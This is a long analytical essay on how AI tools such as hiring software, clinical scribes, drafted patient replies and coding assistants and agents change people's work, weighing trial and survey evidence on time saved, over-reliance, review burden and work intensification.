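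The recruiters had to judge applicants' mathematical ability from their résumés. *Human-AI collaboration* (Collins, 2024) quotes Ethan Mollick's account, according to which the data came from an international test of adult skills, so there was a right answer, but the résumés did not make it obvious. Recruiters with the better algorithm judged less accurately than those with the worse one. According to Big Think, recruiters with the better algorithm spent less time on each résumé, followed the recommendations blindly and did not improve with practice. Those with the worse algorithm stayed alert and got better at working with it.

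Dell'Acqua's explanation is that better advice gives people less reason to make an effort. Suppose one tool judges 70 of 100 applicants correctly, and an alert recruiter catches half of its 30 mistakes, so together they get 85 right. If a better tool gets 80 right and the recruiter stops checking, the total stays at 80, and hiring is worse than with the weaker tool.

But if the second tool were right about 90 applicants, the firm would do better with it even if the recruiter never checked its work. Dell'Acqua's result therefore doesn't show that firms should prefer weak software, and today's models may well be accurate enough at some screening tasks that checking them is a poor use of time. A recruiter who doesn't check, though, is no longer exercising judgement. The remaining errors may also fall mostly on one kind of applicant, such as people with unusual careers, and nobody would notice.

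More recent studies confirm that AI assessments influence recruiters, though this doesn't always mean that recruiters rely on them too much. In the field experiments in *Better Together* (2025), recruiters shortlisted people for real jobs. One group saw each applicant's résumé and a score for it, while another also saw a report that an AI had written after interviewing the applicant. A hiring manager then interviewed the shortlisted candidates and passed or failed each one, without knowing which group had chosen them. Recruiters with the report picked people with weaker résumé scores but stronger skills in the AI's assessment, and their choices passed more often. Because the report's advice was good, recruiters could have achieved this result either by weighing it carefully or by simply following it.

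A study can detect over-reliance only if it includes wrong advice. *No Thoughts Just AI*, cited in *Resume-ing Control* (2026), examines language models' biased hiring recommendations, which, according to its title, "alter human decision making and limit human autonomy". *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment systems, favours substantive human review over "a decorative approval button", but cautions that its evidence does not establish that reviewed decisions were more accurate or fair.

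People don't always defer to software. Jabarian and Henkel cite research in which judges often overrode algorithmic recommendations and radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight. A firm that wants recruiters to think for themselves could show them the evidence without a verdict, as PSG did, or ask for their opinion before revealing the software's recommendation. Neither method guarantees that they will study the evidence. A PSG recruiter with a long queue could have skipped the recording and relied on the language test. Recruiters gave less weight to AI interviews, as one would expect if some of them did this.

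## Clinicians: automated notes and draft replies

Doctors who use note-taking software hold the conversation themselves and hand over only the writing, so they are better placed to notice a mistake than PSG's recruiters, who had to judge interviews they had not attended. Doctors in the United States spend an average of 2.3 hours on documentation for every 8 hours of patient care, according to *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* (Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, April 2026).

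Hospitals have tried to reduce this work with ambient scribes, which listen to a visit and draft the clinical note, and with tools that draft replies to patients' messages. Both are meant to leave clinicians with more attention for patients.

### From the conversation to the signed note

Doctors in Stanford's emergency department can use an AI scribe by recording their conversation with a patient on a phone app. Software of this kind transcribes the conversation, separating the speakers, and a language model turns the transcript into a structured note. According to *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden*, the draft appears within minutes in four sections of the patient's electronic record: the history of the illness, the physical examination, the results, and the assessment and plan. The note also includes a statement that the doctor told the patient about the recording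 and reviewed the text.

The sections of a clinical note differ in how much judgement they need. The history is largely what the patient said, so drafting it is close to repetitive text processing. The assessment and plan sets out what the doctor thinks is wrong and what to do about it. If the doctor didn't say this aloud, the software's draft will either omit it or contain a guess.

### What the randomised trials found

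*Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (*NEJM AI*, 2025) reports a trial at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). It randomly assigned 238 outpatient doctors to use one of two AI scribes, Microsoft's DAX Copilot or Nabla, or to write notes as usual. Over two months from November 2024, doctors with Nabla reduced their time on notes by 9.5 per cent compared with the control group. Those with DAX reduced it by 1.7 per cent, which could easily be chance.

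These are intention-to-treat effects, and doctors used Nabla in only 29.5 per cent of their visits and DAX in 33.5 per cent. If all the time saved with Nabla came from the visits in which doctors used it, Nabla cut the time spent on those notes by about a third.

DAX saved doctors no measurable time, but it seems to have relieved their work exhaustion at least as much as Nabla, which did save time. On a scale from 0 to 4, exhaustion scores fell by 0.32 points with DAX and 0.23 with Nabla, relative to the control group, though the Nabla result narrowly misses statistical significance. Perhaps visits are less tiring when a doctor doesn't have to listen, remember and type at once. The doctors also knew which group they were in, and those who had received a new tool may have answered more positively.

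The other *NEJM AI* trial gave 66 practitioners at the University of Wisconsin a scribe made by Abridge. They started on one of three randomly chosen dates, and those still waiting served as a comparison. Median use was 71 per cent, according to the slides for *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026). This was over twice the rate at UCLA, perhaps because participants had to be willing to use the tool, complete training and see at least 20 patients a week. They saved about 20 minutes on notes per 8-hour day. Burnout scores fell by 20 per cent, according to *Grand Rounds January 30, 2026* (Rethinking Clinical Trials, 2026), but professional fulfilment did not improve significantly.

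The same summary reports 30 minutes less work outside working hours. When Afshar and Baumann leave out the highest 3 per cent of observations, the reduction falls to 11 minutes and is no longer statistically significant. They attribute the outliers to scaling the data to an 8-hour day. For example, someone who sees patients for one hour and writes notes for an hour in the evening would count as doing 8 hours of evening work per working day. Yet the ten participants who gave interviews described after-hours work as "rare" once they had the scribe.

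Chowdhury, Casey and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing ambient scribes*, had 160 volunteers in a trial at Duke University try two scribes in random order. Burnout fell with both, but nobody worked without a scribe, so we can't tell how much of the fall the scribes caused. One saved about three minutes a day more on notes than the other. Neither had much effect on after-hours work.

*Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* (Gong, Bang and Lee, 2026) pooled earlier studies and also found that scribes reduced burnout. Gong, Bang and Lee rate this evidence as low-certainty, partly because there are few studies and the participants were volunteers who adopted the tools early.

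All these trials depended on clinicians catching the scribe's mistakes. Doctors at UCLA said they "occasionally" saw clinically significant inaccuracies, which leaves out any they missed. At Duke, five participants reported moderate safety concerns, such as words attributed to the wrong speaker and omissions from the assessment and plan, according to *Curbside Consult with Dr. Jayne 3/23/26* (Dr. Jayne, 2026), a doctor's column on medical software. The Wisconsin team used a language model to grade nearly 8,000 notes. The average mark for accuracy was 4.44 out of 5. The lowest-scoring criterion, at 3.97, was synthesis, or how well a note brings separate facts together. Of the criteria graded, it also most resembles judgement.

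### All clinicians with access, and the regular users

The largest comparison, by Rotenstein and colleagues, was not randomised. It followed 8,581 clinicians at five American academic health systems between June 2023 and August 2025. Of these, 1,809 received a scribe, mostly because they had asked for one. The difference-in-differences estimates compare these 1,809 with colleagues who did not have a scribe at the time.

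| Change per 8 hours of scheduled patient care | Everyone given a scribe | Those who used it in at least half of visits |
|---|---|---|
| Time on documentation | −16.0 minutes | −27.3 minutes |
| All time in the electronic record | −13.4 minutes | −21.3 minutes |
| Time in the record outside scheduled hours | −3.1 minutes (not significant) | −5.5 minutes (not significant) |
| Visits per week | +0.5 | +1.0 |

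Across all clinicians given an AI scribe, documentation time fell by 10 per cent, but total time in the record fell by only 3 per cent. Clinicians apparently used some of the time they saved on notes for other work in the record, which Rotenstein and colleagues suggest may have included checking documentation for accuracy, answering patients' messages and dealing with test results. If so, they spent part of the saved time on checking and part on tasks they already had.

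Only about a third of clinicians given an AI scribe used it in at least half of their visits. Making the rest use it as often would not necessarily double a hospital's savings, because the regular users may be those whose patients and habits suit the tool best.

Laboratory results are much stronger. *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation*, a 2026 study of simulated visits, found that documentation took up 36.3 per cent of the visit without a scribe and 11.2 per cent with one, but the whole visit was not significantly shorter.

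### Where the minutes went

Neither of the *NEJM AI* trials recorded what clinicians did with the time they saved, except for after-hours work in Wisconsin. Rotenstein and colleagues did not assess this either. The best evidence on attention to patients therefore comes from a much smaller study in Singapore. In *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients* (Tan and Heng, 2026), observers timed nine clinicians during 169 consultations, some with a scribe and some without. With the scribe, documentation time fell from 5.3 to 4.5 minutes per consultation, and eye contact rose from 70 to 77 per cent of the time. Consultations lasted about 11 minutes either way, so patients got roughly 50 seconds more eye contact, about as much time as clinicians saved on documentation.

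This is close to what hospitals promised, although clinicians may look at their patients more when somebody is recording whether they do. Eye contact also isn't the same as judgement. A doctor who watches the patient may notice something that changes the diagnosis, but Tan and Heng did not test whether this happened.

There is less evidence that clinicians see more patients. The extra half a visit a week in the five American systems is relative to colleagues without a scribe. In the raw averages, weekly visits fell in both groups, from 28.2 to 26.8 for clinicians with scribes and from 26.3 to 24.5 for those without, so the scribes may have slowed a decline rather than increased visits. MGRI Blog's *Ambient AI Scribes and Human Scribes Reduce Emergency Physician Documentation Burden* reports no rise in hourly productivity across 198,000 emergency department visits.

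Billing can rise without more patients. Rotenstein and colleagues estimate that a scribe brought in an additional $167 per clinician per month, through extra visits, higher charges for the same visits, or both. At the Providence health system, billing units rose immediately but the number of patients did not, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Providence Continues to Measure Impact of Ambient AI on Its Clinicians*. Doctors may already have been doing this work without recording it, or the software may make ordinary visits sound more complicated. In Wisconsin, professional coders found that billed diagnoses matched the note better when the scribe had drafted it (6.87 out of 10, compared with 5.94). This gives some support to the first explanation, but it concerns diagnoses rather than the visit complexity the hospital charged for.

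Clinicians do not reliably finish earlier either. Clinicians in the five-system study spent about 3.5 hours in the record outside scheduled hours for every 8 hours of scheduled care before they received a scribe, so a fall of 3.1 minutes would hardly be noticeable even if it were real. Results elsewhere are mixed. *Ambient AI cut chart closure time up to 39% at Jefferson Health* (Bruce, 2026) reports that after-hours work fell by up to 16.6 per cent, but that is the best result, not the average. A study of 99 clinicians using DAX, cited in *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026), found that they saved about 46 seconds of documentation per patient but spent significantly more time in the record after hours.

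Some of the savings came from replacing human scribes. After its trial, Wisconsin's health system expanded the software to 556 practitioners, while the number of practitioners using remote human scribes fell from 250 to 35. This cut costs by $4.4 million. Doctors who lose a human scribe may have more writing to do. In the emergency departments, human scribes saved doctors 3.3 minutes per note and AI scribes saved 1.6, though doctors were not randomly assigned to either. Dr. Jayne recalls that many human scribes were students hoping to enter medical school, so these cuts may also remove a way into the profession.

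### Draft replies to patients

Patients can write to their doctors through a hospital's online portal. From 2023, several American hospitals used GPT-4 to draft replies, which clinicians could edit, send or discard.

*AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication* (Tai-Seale et al., 2024) examined 10,679 replies by 122 doctors. In the group that received drafts first, median reading time rose from 26 seconds to 31. Median reply time fell from 70 seconds to 60, then rose to 65. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI* summarises the overall result as longer reading, no change in reply time and significantly longer replies.

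Even the increase in reading time may not be entirely due to the drafts. Among doctors who got access later, reading time rose from 25 seconds to 29 in the middle period, when they presumably had no drafts yet, and then to 32.

Some doctors in the study liked having a starting point and a more sympathetic tone. Others found the drafts too nice, or too quick to suggest an appointment. In the published examples, doctors kept the pleasantries and rewrote the medical advice. This is a small example of the promised division of labour, in which software does the routine part and people supply the judgement, but it did not save any time.

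A pilot at Stanford in 2023 had a similar result. Physician's Weekly reports that 162 clinicians used the drafts for 20 per cent of replies on average, with no change in the time they spent reading or writing. But among the 73 who completed surveys before and after, the average task-load score fell from 61 to 47, according to Medical Xpress (2024). Editing a draft may feel easier than writing a reply from scratch, even when it takes as long.

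Later research has found broadly similar results. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of drafted replies from 2023 to 2025. In real clinics, staff seldom used the drafts, which nearly always needed editing, and time savings were inconsistent. These studies mostly tested older models, so the drafts have probably improved since.

### When checking costs as much as writing

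*AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (2025) breaks the time down. The figures, in seconds, are medians, so the parts do not add up to the totals.

| How the clinician replied | Reading before starting | Writing or editing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| From a blank page | 34 | 88 | 157 |
| From a draft, keeping at least a tenth of it | 53 | 74 | 153 |
| From a draft, keeping less than a tenth | 54 | 100 | 171 |

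Clinicians who used a draft spent 14 seconds less on writing but 19 seconds more on reading, which offset the saving. Total times did not differ significantly. Clinicians chose when to use a draft, so the messages answered with and without one may differ.

Suppose a doctor takes *w* seconds to write a reply without a draft, *r* seconds to read and check a draft, and *e* seconds to correct a usable one. If a share *p* of drafts is usable and the doctor writes the other replies from scratch, the average time per reply is *r* + *pe* + (1 − *p*)*w*. The drafts save time on average only if *p* is greater than *r* / (*w* − *e*).

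If a reply takes 40 seconds to write, and a draft takes 20 seconds to check and 10 to correct, two-thirds of the drafts must be usable before the tool saves any time. If a clinical note takes five minutes to write, and a draft takes one minute to check and one to correct, only a quarter of the drafts must be usable. This is one reason scribes save some time while drafted replies generally don't.

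A better model produces more usable drafts that need fewer corrections, but the doctor who signs the text still has to read it. Even if every draft were perfect, the 40-second reply would still take 20 seconds, so the tool could save at most half the time on replies and, by the same reasoning, 80 per cent on notes. Long-winded drafts lower these limits, and both kinds of tool have tended to write more than clinicians do.

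Checking also takes longer when the facts are not at hand. A doctor who reviews a note in the evening, rather than straight after the visit, may not remember which knee hurt. To check a draft reply about a patient's medication, the doctor may have to open the record and confirm the dose. They would have had to do that to write the reply themselves, so the draft saves only the typing. Omissions are even harder to catch, because nothing in the text points to them.

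Clinicians can skip this checking. Dr. Jayne points out that whoever signs a note is responsible for its accuracy, whether a person or software drafted it, but still sees too many colleagues who obviously don't proofread. A skipped review shows up in software logs as time saved, so some of the savings in these studies may come from less careful reading. Gong and colleagues warn that clinicians may not read polished AI text critically. None of the studies they reviewed used a validated measure of the burden of checking.

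Writing a note can also help a doctor think, which matters most for those still in training. Rotenstein and colleagues call documentation critical to how residents learn, but only 37 residents in their study received a scribe, and they did not test whether those residents learned less. A study of colonoscopy suggests that even experienced doctors can lose skill after working with AI.

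## Software companies: more coding, wider jobs and more review

A programmer who accepts code from a language model, like a doctor who signs a drafted note, must answer for text they didn't write. Programming is easier to study, though, because software teams keep a dated record of who wrote, checked and approved each change. These records can show what people do after a tool speeds up part of their job, which most of the trials of clinical notes did not measure.

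*Generative AI and the Nature of Work* (Hoffmann, Boysel and colleagues, 2024) analysed such records for 187,489 programmers from July 2022 to July 2024. They worked on open-source software, which anyone may read, copy and change, and shared it through the website GitHub. The tool was GitHub Copilot, which is separate from the office assistant also called Copilot. It ran on a model from the GPT-3 series and worked as autocomplete. When a programmer typed the first line of a function, for example, Copilot suggested the rest.

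### What free access to Copilot changed

Comparing programmers who pay for an AI tool with those who don't would have the same weakness as the accounting study. But GitHub gave Copilot free to people who maintained projects that its secret formula ranked as popular enough. Most others had to pay $10 a month after a trial period.

If the cutoff fell at 1,000th place, the people behind the project ranked 995th would get Copilot free and those behind the project ranked 1,005th would not. The two groups should otherwise be very similar, since nobody outside GitHub knew where the cutoff was or how to get past it. If behaviour changes abruptly at the cutoff, free access is the most likely cause. This method, called a regression discontinuity design, works like a small randomised trial among people near the cutoff, but it can't measure Copilot's effect on people far from it.

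Just inside the cutoff, coding's share of what people did on GitHub rose by 5.4 percentage points, from about 44 to 49 per cent. The share of project management, such as sorting problem reports and reviewing other people's changes, fell by 10 points, from about 40 to 30 per cent. These are shares of recorded actions rather than hours, so uploading a week's work can count the same as closing a query that took ten seconds to answer.

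The effects are too large to take literally. Free access raised the share of people who ever used Copilot by only about 6 percentage points, from 10 to 16 per cent. Even if access changed how all of that 16 per cent worked, each would have had to cut project management by about 62 points to produce an average fall of 10, and the average person started with only 40. Perhaps GitHub's data missed some Copilot use, or people on the two sides of the cutoff differed in some other way. The direction of the effects is easier to believe, because Hoffmann and colleagues found the same pattern with difference-in-differences and among programmers who used a company email address.

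### More code and less coordination

Part of the shift came from people working more on their own. Those with free access uploaded more code directly and started more projects, but submitted slightly fewer changes for others to approve. They also reviewed fewer changes and asked fewer colleagues for reviews. In Scientific American's *AI was supposed to save coders time*, Hoffmann said that with AI "there's not a lot of need to interact much with others".

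They also took part in about 15 more projects that were new to them than people just outside the cutoff, and their exposure to new programming languages was 22 per cent higher. People with less experience on GitHub and fewer followers moved further towards coding.

Hoffmann and colleagues start from a simple economic model in which people do more coding when it takes less effort, much as they might buy more of something when its price falls. The claim that automation frees people for judgement assumes the opposite, that someone who finishes a task sooner will turn to something else. In the model, people may do more or less project management, depending on whether it goes with coding or replaces it. In their data it behaved like a replacement, so people did less of it as they coded more.

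Hoffmann and colleagues call coding "core work", partly because surveys show that open-source developers prefer it to managing a project. But core work doesn't always involve making decisions. Deciding whether a widely used program should include a stranger's change takes a lot of judgement, and the study counts it as project management. Writing code can take as much judgement, or it can be as routine as building another nearly identical form. Some of the coordination that developers gave up was routine too, so the study can't show whether their work involved more decisions or fewer. It does show that they moved towards producing things and away from dealing with other people.

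Evidence from inside firms shows almost no change. Chen and Stratton, in *Does AI Assistance Mean Engineers Are Doing Less Coding Work?*, used a language model and a second program trained on its labels to classify about 17 million work tickets from 500 firms. These are short descriptions of tasks, such as fixing a bug or planning a feature. Before firms bought the coding tools Copilot or Cursor, 54 per cent of an engineer's tickets were for tasks that AI could easily help with. Adoption raised this share by one percentage point. For someone with 20 tickets a month, that is one extra coding ticket every five months.

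Chen and Stratton conclude that the tools "amplify demand for coding output", which seems strong for such a small change. Their result is better evidence against a shift towards judgement. The tickets that AI could help with were less likely to involve planning or decisions under uncertainty, so their share should have fallen if the tools had freed engineers for such work. Tickets are an imperfect measure, since a conversation about strategy may never be recorded in one. Jellyfish, which supplied the data and sells software for tracking engineering teams, says the researchers also found no significant rise in the number of features firms released.

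### Agents that take on whole tasks

With autocomplete, the programmer still controls every line. A coding agent takes a task described in ordinary language, reads the relevant files, writes the changes and often tests them. The programmer has to describe the task well and decide whether to accept the result, which looks much more like the job that firms promise, with more time for judgement.

Suproteem Sarkar of the University of Chicago studied what happened when Cursor made an agent, released in November 2024, its default way of producing code. According to Research-Driven Engineering Leadership's *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?*, 24 organisations with access to Cursor then merged 39 per cent more changes a week than would be expected from the trend in eight organisations without it. Merging a change means approving it and adding it to the main version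 of the software. The organisations with Cursor did not reverse significantly more of these changes over the next six months.

Experienced programmers were more likely to plan with the agent before asking it for code. They also accepted its code more often, by 6 per cent for each additional 6.6 years of experience. With autocomplete, less experienced programmers had accepted more. Perhaps experienced people get better code because they describe tasks better. But a high acceptance rate may also mean that users can't see what is wrong with the code. Designers accepted the agent's code 14 per cent more often than engineers did, though they probably weren't better at judging it.

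LeadDev's *New study suggests major productivity boost when using Cursor's coding agent* (2025) quotes Sarkar's suggestion that the work may move from typing code to "instructing and evaluating agents". Nearly two-thirds of people's first messages asked the agent to write code, while others asked for a plan or an explanation. The data cover messages and merged changes, so they don't measure how much of the week people spent instructing and evaluating agents.

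Anthropic (2025), which makes the model Claude, surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them. They said they used Claude in 59 per cent of their work, up from 28 per cent a year earlier, and that it made them 50 per cent more productive. But more than half said they could "fully delegate" at most a fifth of their work. They handed over tasks that were dull, unimportant or easy to check, and usually kept design and planning for themselves.

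This is close to the promised division of labour, but it left people little free time. For most kinds of task, staff reported spending a little less time and producing a lot more. They also estimated that 27 per cent of the work they did with Claude would not otherwise have happened, such as building dashboards or tidying old code. If these percentages refer to time, about a sixth of their week went on such extra tasks. Anthropic could not tell how people had used the time they saved, and some said they spent more time on a task with Claude, partly because they had to clean up code they hadn't written.

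The tasks that staff kept for themselves were also changing. Planning and design rose from 1 to 10 per cent of Anthropic's use of its coding agent in six months. Within a year, people may delegate work that they now count as human judgement. Anthropic's staff are unusually keen and well-informed users, so the changes at other firms may come later or be smaller.

Explaining a task to an agent is also work. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) describes a study of 19 developers who used Cursor. Some gave the agent an entire task, while others broke the task into steps and gave it one step at a time. The main obstacle was that the agent lacked knowledge developers had never written down. One engineer at Anthropic also complained that the agent lacked this kind of knowledge about how a team's code worked, and found some tasks quicker to do than to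 explain.

Some evidence suggests that developers are moving towards making decisions. Tang, Zhao and Karahanna (2026) conclude in *More Than Productivity?* that delegating to agents shifts developers from "downstream implementers toward upstream decision-makers". Their conference paper examines whether developers take on higher-level roles in working with others. Measuring roles comes closer to measuring judgement than counting coding actions does, but it does not show how much time developers spend making decisions. The finding is also the reverse of what Hoffmann and colleagues found with autocomplete, so agents may change jobs differently.

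### Who reviews the extra code

A team of ten might have 350 hours a week for writing and reviewing code. If each change takes three hours to write and half an hour to review, the team completes 100 changes a week. An agent then cuts the writing time to one hour per change, including prompting.

| | Before the agent | With the agent | With the agent, if each review takes an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
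| Changes completed | 100 | 233 | 175 |
| Hours spent writing | 300 | 233 | 175 |
| Hours spent reviewing | 50 | 117 | 175 |
| Share of time spent reviewing | 14% | 33% | 50% |

Reviews might well take longer, because nobody on the team wrote the code, so nobody can explain it. The figures in the table also depend on everyone being able to review. If only two senior members can, they have 70 hours a week between them. They could do 140 half-hour reviews in that time but only 70 hour-long ones, and at 70 the team would complete fewer changes than it did before it had the agent.

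Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, found signs of such a bottleneck among more than 100,000 GitHub developers. They compared each developer who adopted a tool with one who had been similarly active a year earlier. Autocomplete and two kinds of agent together raised the number of commits, or saved changes, by 180 per cent. The number of projects people worked on rose by 50 per cent, and finished releases by only 30 per cent. MIT Sloan notes that the researchers did not estimate how agents that work unattended affect releases, because these agents cannot release software themselves.

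Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each stage of production combines the output of the previous stage, such as code (*X*), with human effort (*H*). They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, so more code is a poor replacement for more human effort. If *X* and *H* have equal weight, output is (½*X*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³) to the power of −⅓. When both start at 1, doubling the code raises output by 21 per cent, and even unlimited code raises it by only 26 per cent. Doubling both would double output.

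If this model is right, firms have a strong reason to move people from writing code to reviewing and releasing it. That would shift work towards judgement, provided reviewers are free to reject code. But the estimates are not from a randomised trial, and developers may adopt an agent just as they start an ambitious project. The number of releases is also a weak measure of value. In four large app marketplaces, developers published more new apps from mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase.

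Direct measurements of review are hard to interpret. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) cites a report by the software company Faros AI on more than 10,000 developers, in which AI adoption was associated with 98 per cent more merged changes and 91 per cent more review time. If the increase in review time is per change, total review time nearly quadrupled. If it is the increase in the total, each change got slightly less review than before. The figure may also measure how long changes waited for a reviewer, rather than how long reviewers worked on them.

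People's own accounts show more clearly how their work is changing. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) reports interviews with 20 people who build agents for software work, most of whom also use them. Sixteen said they now wrote software faster, and none said they had slowed down. But their effort had moved from writing code to checking it and evaluating how agents behaved. One said, "We effortlessly write code, but we put a lot of effort into reviewing it".

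The extra work often falls on somebody other than the person who used the tool. Scientific American describes engineers who have to help colleagues finish software that was started by "vibe coding", which means telling an AI what to build instead of writing the code. Some open-source projects report a rise in poor AI-written submissions, which take up their core developers' time. Hoffmann and colleagues found that people with free access to Copilot reviewed fewer changes. Unless those people received fewer changes to review, somebody else had to review the rest.

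Some of the burden falls on whoever maintains the software later. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025) compared open-source projects that adopted Cursor at different times with similar projects that never did. According to the summary in *Agentic Much?* (2026), the adopters developed faster for the first two months, but their code became more complex and triggered more automated warnings over time. Sarkar found no such decline in quality, but measured it by whether teams reversed a change, and a team can keep awkward code for years.

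Experienced staff are the obvious people to do this review. Feng and Yun (2026) found that experienced staff kept control of agents by delegating in detail, while novices struggled between relying on agents too much and cautiously avoiding them. The accountants in Choi and Xie's study differed in a similar way. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) found that experienced developers valued agents' speed but still cared about software quality. None of these studies measured how many hours of review fell to senior staff. A firm that wants more reviewers may also have to train them differently, because programmers who learn with AI help seem to understand the code less well.

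### The time developers think they save

Most of these accounts depend on people knowing whether a tool has saved them time. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested this in a randomised trial that is now mainly of historical interest. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), 16 developers completed 246 tasks on large projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The trial randomly allowed or barred AI for each task. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used Cursor with versions of Claude from that time.

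AI increased the time developers needed by 19 per cent, although they believed it had cut that time by 20 per cent. They spent less time coding and searching for information, but more time prompting the AI, waiting for it and reviewing its output. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* adds that they accepted less than 44 per cent of the code it generated and spent 9 per cent of their time cleaning up AI code. A manager who asked them whether AI saved time would have been misled. The British officials who were slower in Excel with Copilot seem also to have believed that it saved them time.

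METR (2026) repeated the experiment with newer tools from August 2025. Ten of the original developers took part, along with 47 new ones.

| Group | Change in time when AI was allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Returning developers, late 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| New developers, late 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The later figures suggest that AI had begun to save time, though both are compatible with no effect. METR thinks they probably understate the saving, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30 to 50 per cent of participants said they had held back some tasks because they might be randomly assigned to do them without AI. One said they avoided any task that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

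Leaving out such tasks can hide the whole benefit of AI. If a developer has nine tasks that take five hours each with or without AI, and a tenth that AI cuts from 20 hours to two, AI reduces the total from 65 hours to 47. Without the tenth task, AI appears to save no time. Agents also made time harder to measure, because developers who worked on something else while an agent ran found it hard to say how long either task had taken.

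From February to April 2026, METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers about how much AI had increased their speed and the value of their work. The median answers were three times for speed but only 1.4 to 2 times for value, depending on how the question was worded. METR suspects that people use AI for tasks that have become easy but were never very important, such as making an interactive dashboard for a researcher's data. Only about 2 per cent of the people it emailed replied, and METR's own staff, who know about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains in value.

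Firms' experiences still differ widely. *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) cites a McKinsey study from August 2026 in which 25 per cent of organisations reported that productivity had at least doubled and 30 per cent reported that it had fallen.

### Eight months inside one technology company

From April to December 2025, Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye of the University of California, Berkeley, studied how people used AI at work in an American technology company with about 200 employees. Isarta's *Does AI Reduce Work… or Increase Pressure?* reports that the researchers observed staff on site two days a week and held about forty interviews across engineering, product, design and operations. The company did not require anyone to use AI.

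*AI Doesn’t Reduce Work—It Intensifies It*, the American Association for Physician Leadership's reprint of their *Harvard Business Review* article, reports that AI tools "didn't reduce work, they consistently intensified it". Work intensified in three ways.

People's jobs became wider because AI made them feel able to do things they would previously have left to someone else or not done at all. Counts notes in the university's own account of the study that they often did so without being asked. Firms hope for some of this. For example, a designer who builds a working prototype instead of waiting for an engineer may make better design decisions. But if the prototype only half works, an engineer has to help fix it, which widens the engineer's job too, with less welcome work.

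Employees also sent prompts to AI at lunch, during breaks and in meetings, and some found their breaks less refreshing than before. A prompt takes only a few seconds, so people may not think of it as work or mention it in a survey. But someone who gives an agent a task before lunch and checks the result while eating has given up part of the break, even if their recorded hours stay the same.

Finally, people worked on several tasks at once. Willison (2026), in *AI Doesn’t Reduce Work—It Intensifies It*, quotes a passage from the article in which workers wrote code by hand while AI produced another version, ran several agents in parallel, or revived old tasks because AI could handle them in the background. If an agent takes 20 minutes, starting something else seems a better use of the time than waiting. But someone running three agents has to remember what each is doing and judge each result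 after an interruption. They may make more decisions per hour than before, with less time to think about each one.

These observations explain how a tool can save time on each task without leaving anyone time to spare. Software logs would not have shown why people revived old tasks, and a survey might have missed the prompts they sent at lunch. Employees also took on work that managers hadn't asked for, so workloads may grow even at a firm that doesn't raise its targets.

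But the researchers studied a single company and had no comparison group. If the company was growing fast or short of staff in 2025, its employees might have worked harder that year even without AI. Software engineers were also worried about layoffs, which would have given them a reason to take on more. The researchers were absent on most days and relied largely on what people told them about their evenings. They describe the research as still in progress. The study is good evidence that work can intensify and of how it does so, but it can't show how common this is or how many hours AI added.

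A larger dataset tentatively supports the same conclusion. Scientific American describes a report by Multitudes, a company that helps firms track engineering work, on more than 500 developers who had adopted AI. They merged 27.2 per cent more code changes and made 19.6 per cent more commits outside their usual hours. If total commits rose as fast as merged changes, the share made outside usual hours fell slightly. The report does not prove that AI caused either increase, although the company's chief executive says interviews suggested developers felt under pressure to produce more.

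In the randomised trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot, by contrast, regular users worked less outside their usual hours. The tools and firms were different, and national data on working hours are a better guide to which result is typical. The kind of work may also matter, because office workers have a limited number of emails to answer, while a software company can nearly always find something else to build.

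## Denmark, Korea and the United States: where saved hours go

The case studies each followed people who used one tool or worked for one kind of employer, so they can't show what is typical. National surveys also reach people who tried a chatbot once and gave up. In Denmark, researchers can compare survey answers with official records of respondents' pay and hours.

*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) covers 11 occupations in which chatbots could easily help, including accountants, office clerks, customer support staff, personnel specialists, software developers and teachers. Statistics Denmark invited 115,000 workers in these occupations to answer a survey in late 2024, and about 25,000 from 7,000 workplaces did. The researchers linked their answers to monthly records of pay, hours and occupation up to December 2024, two years after ChatGPT came out. ChatGPT was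 still the chatbot most respondents used.

Users reported saving about 3 per cent of their working hours, or 72 minutes in a 40-hour week. Marketing staff saved 6.1 per cent, office clerks 2.2, accountants 1.6 and teachers 0.7. These estimates are rough because people chose from broad ranges. Someone who used a chatbot once a week and ticked "between 15 minutes and an hour" is counted as saving the midpoint, 37.5 minutes a week, or 1.6 per cent.

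### Other tasks, and what they were

Humlum and Vestergaard report that 85 per cent of users moved the time they saved to other job tasks. About 29 per cent did more of the same task, 7 per cent took more breaks and 6 per cent took more leisure. This appears to strongly support the claim that automation moves people to better work.

But the 85 per cent covers only the three-quarters of users who reported any saving, so it amounts to about 64 per cent of all users. Respondents also said what they would "expect" to do if a chatbot saved time on a task, which may differ from what they did. They could tick several answers, so the percentages add up to 127, and they weren't asked how many minutes went to each.

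"Other tasks" don't necessarily involve judgement either, because they can be as routine as some of the accountants' extra client contact. The figure is good evidence that people expect to shift time between tasks, but not of what kind of work they will shift it to.

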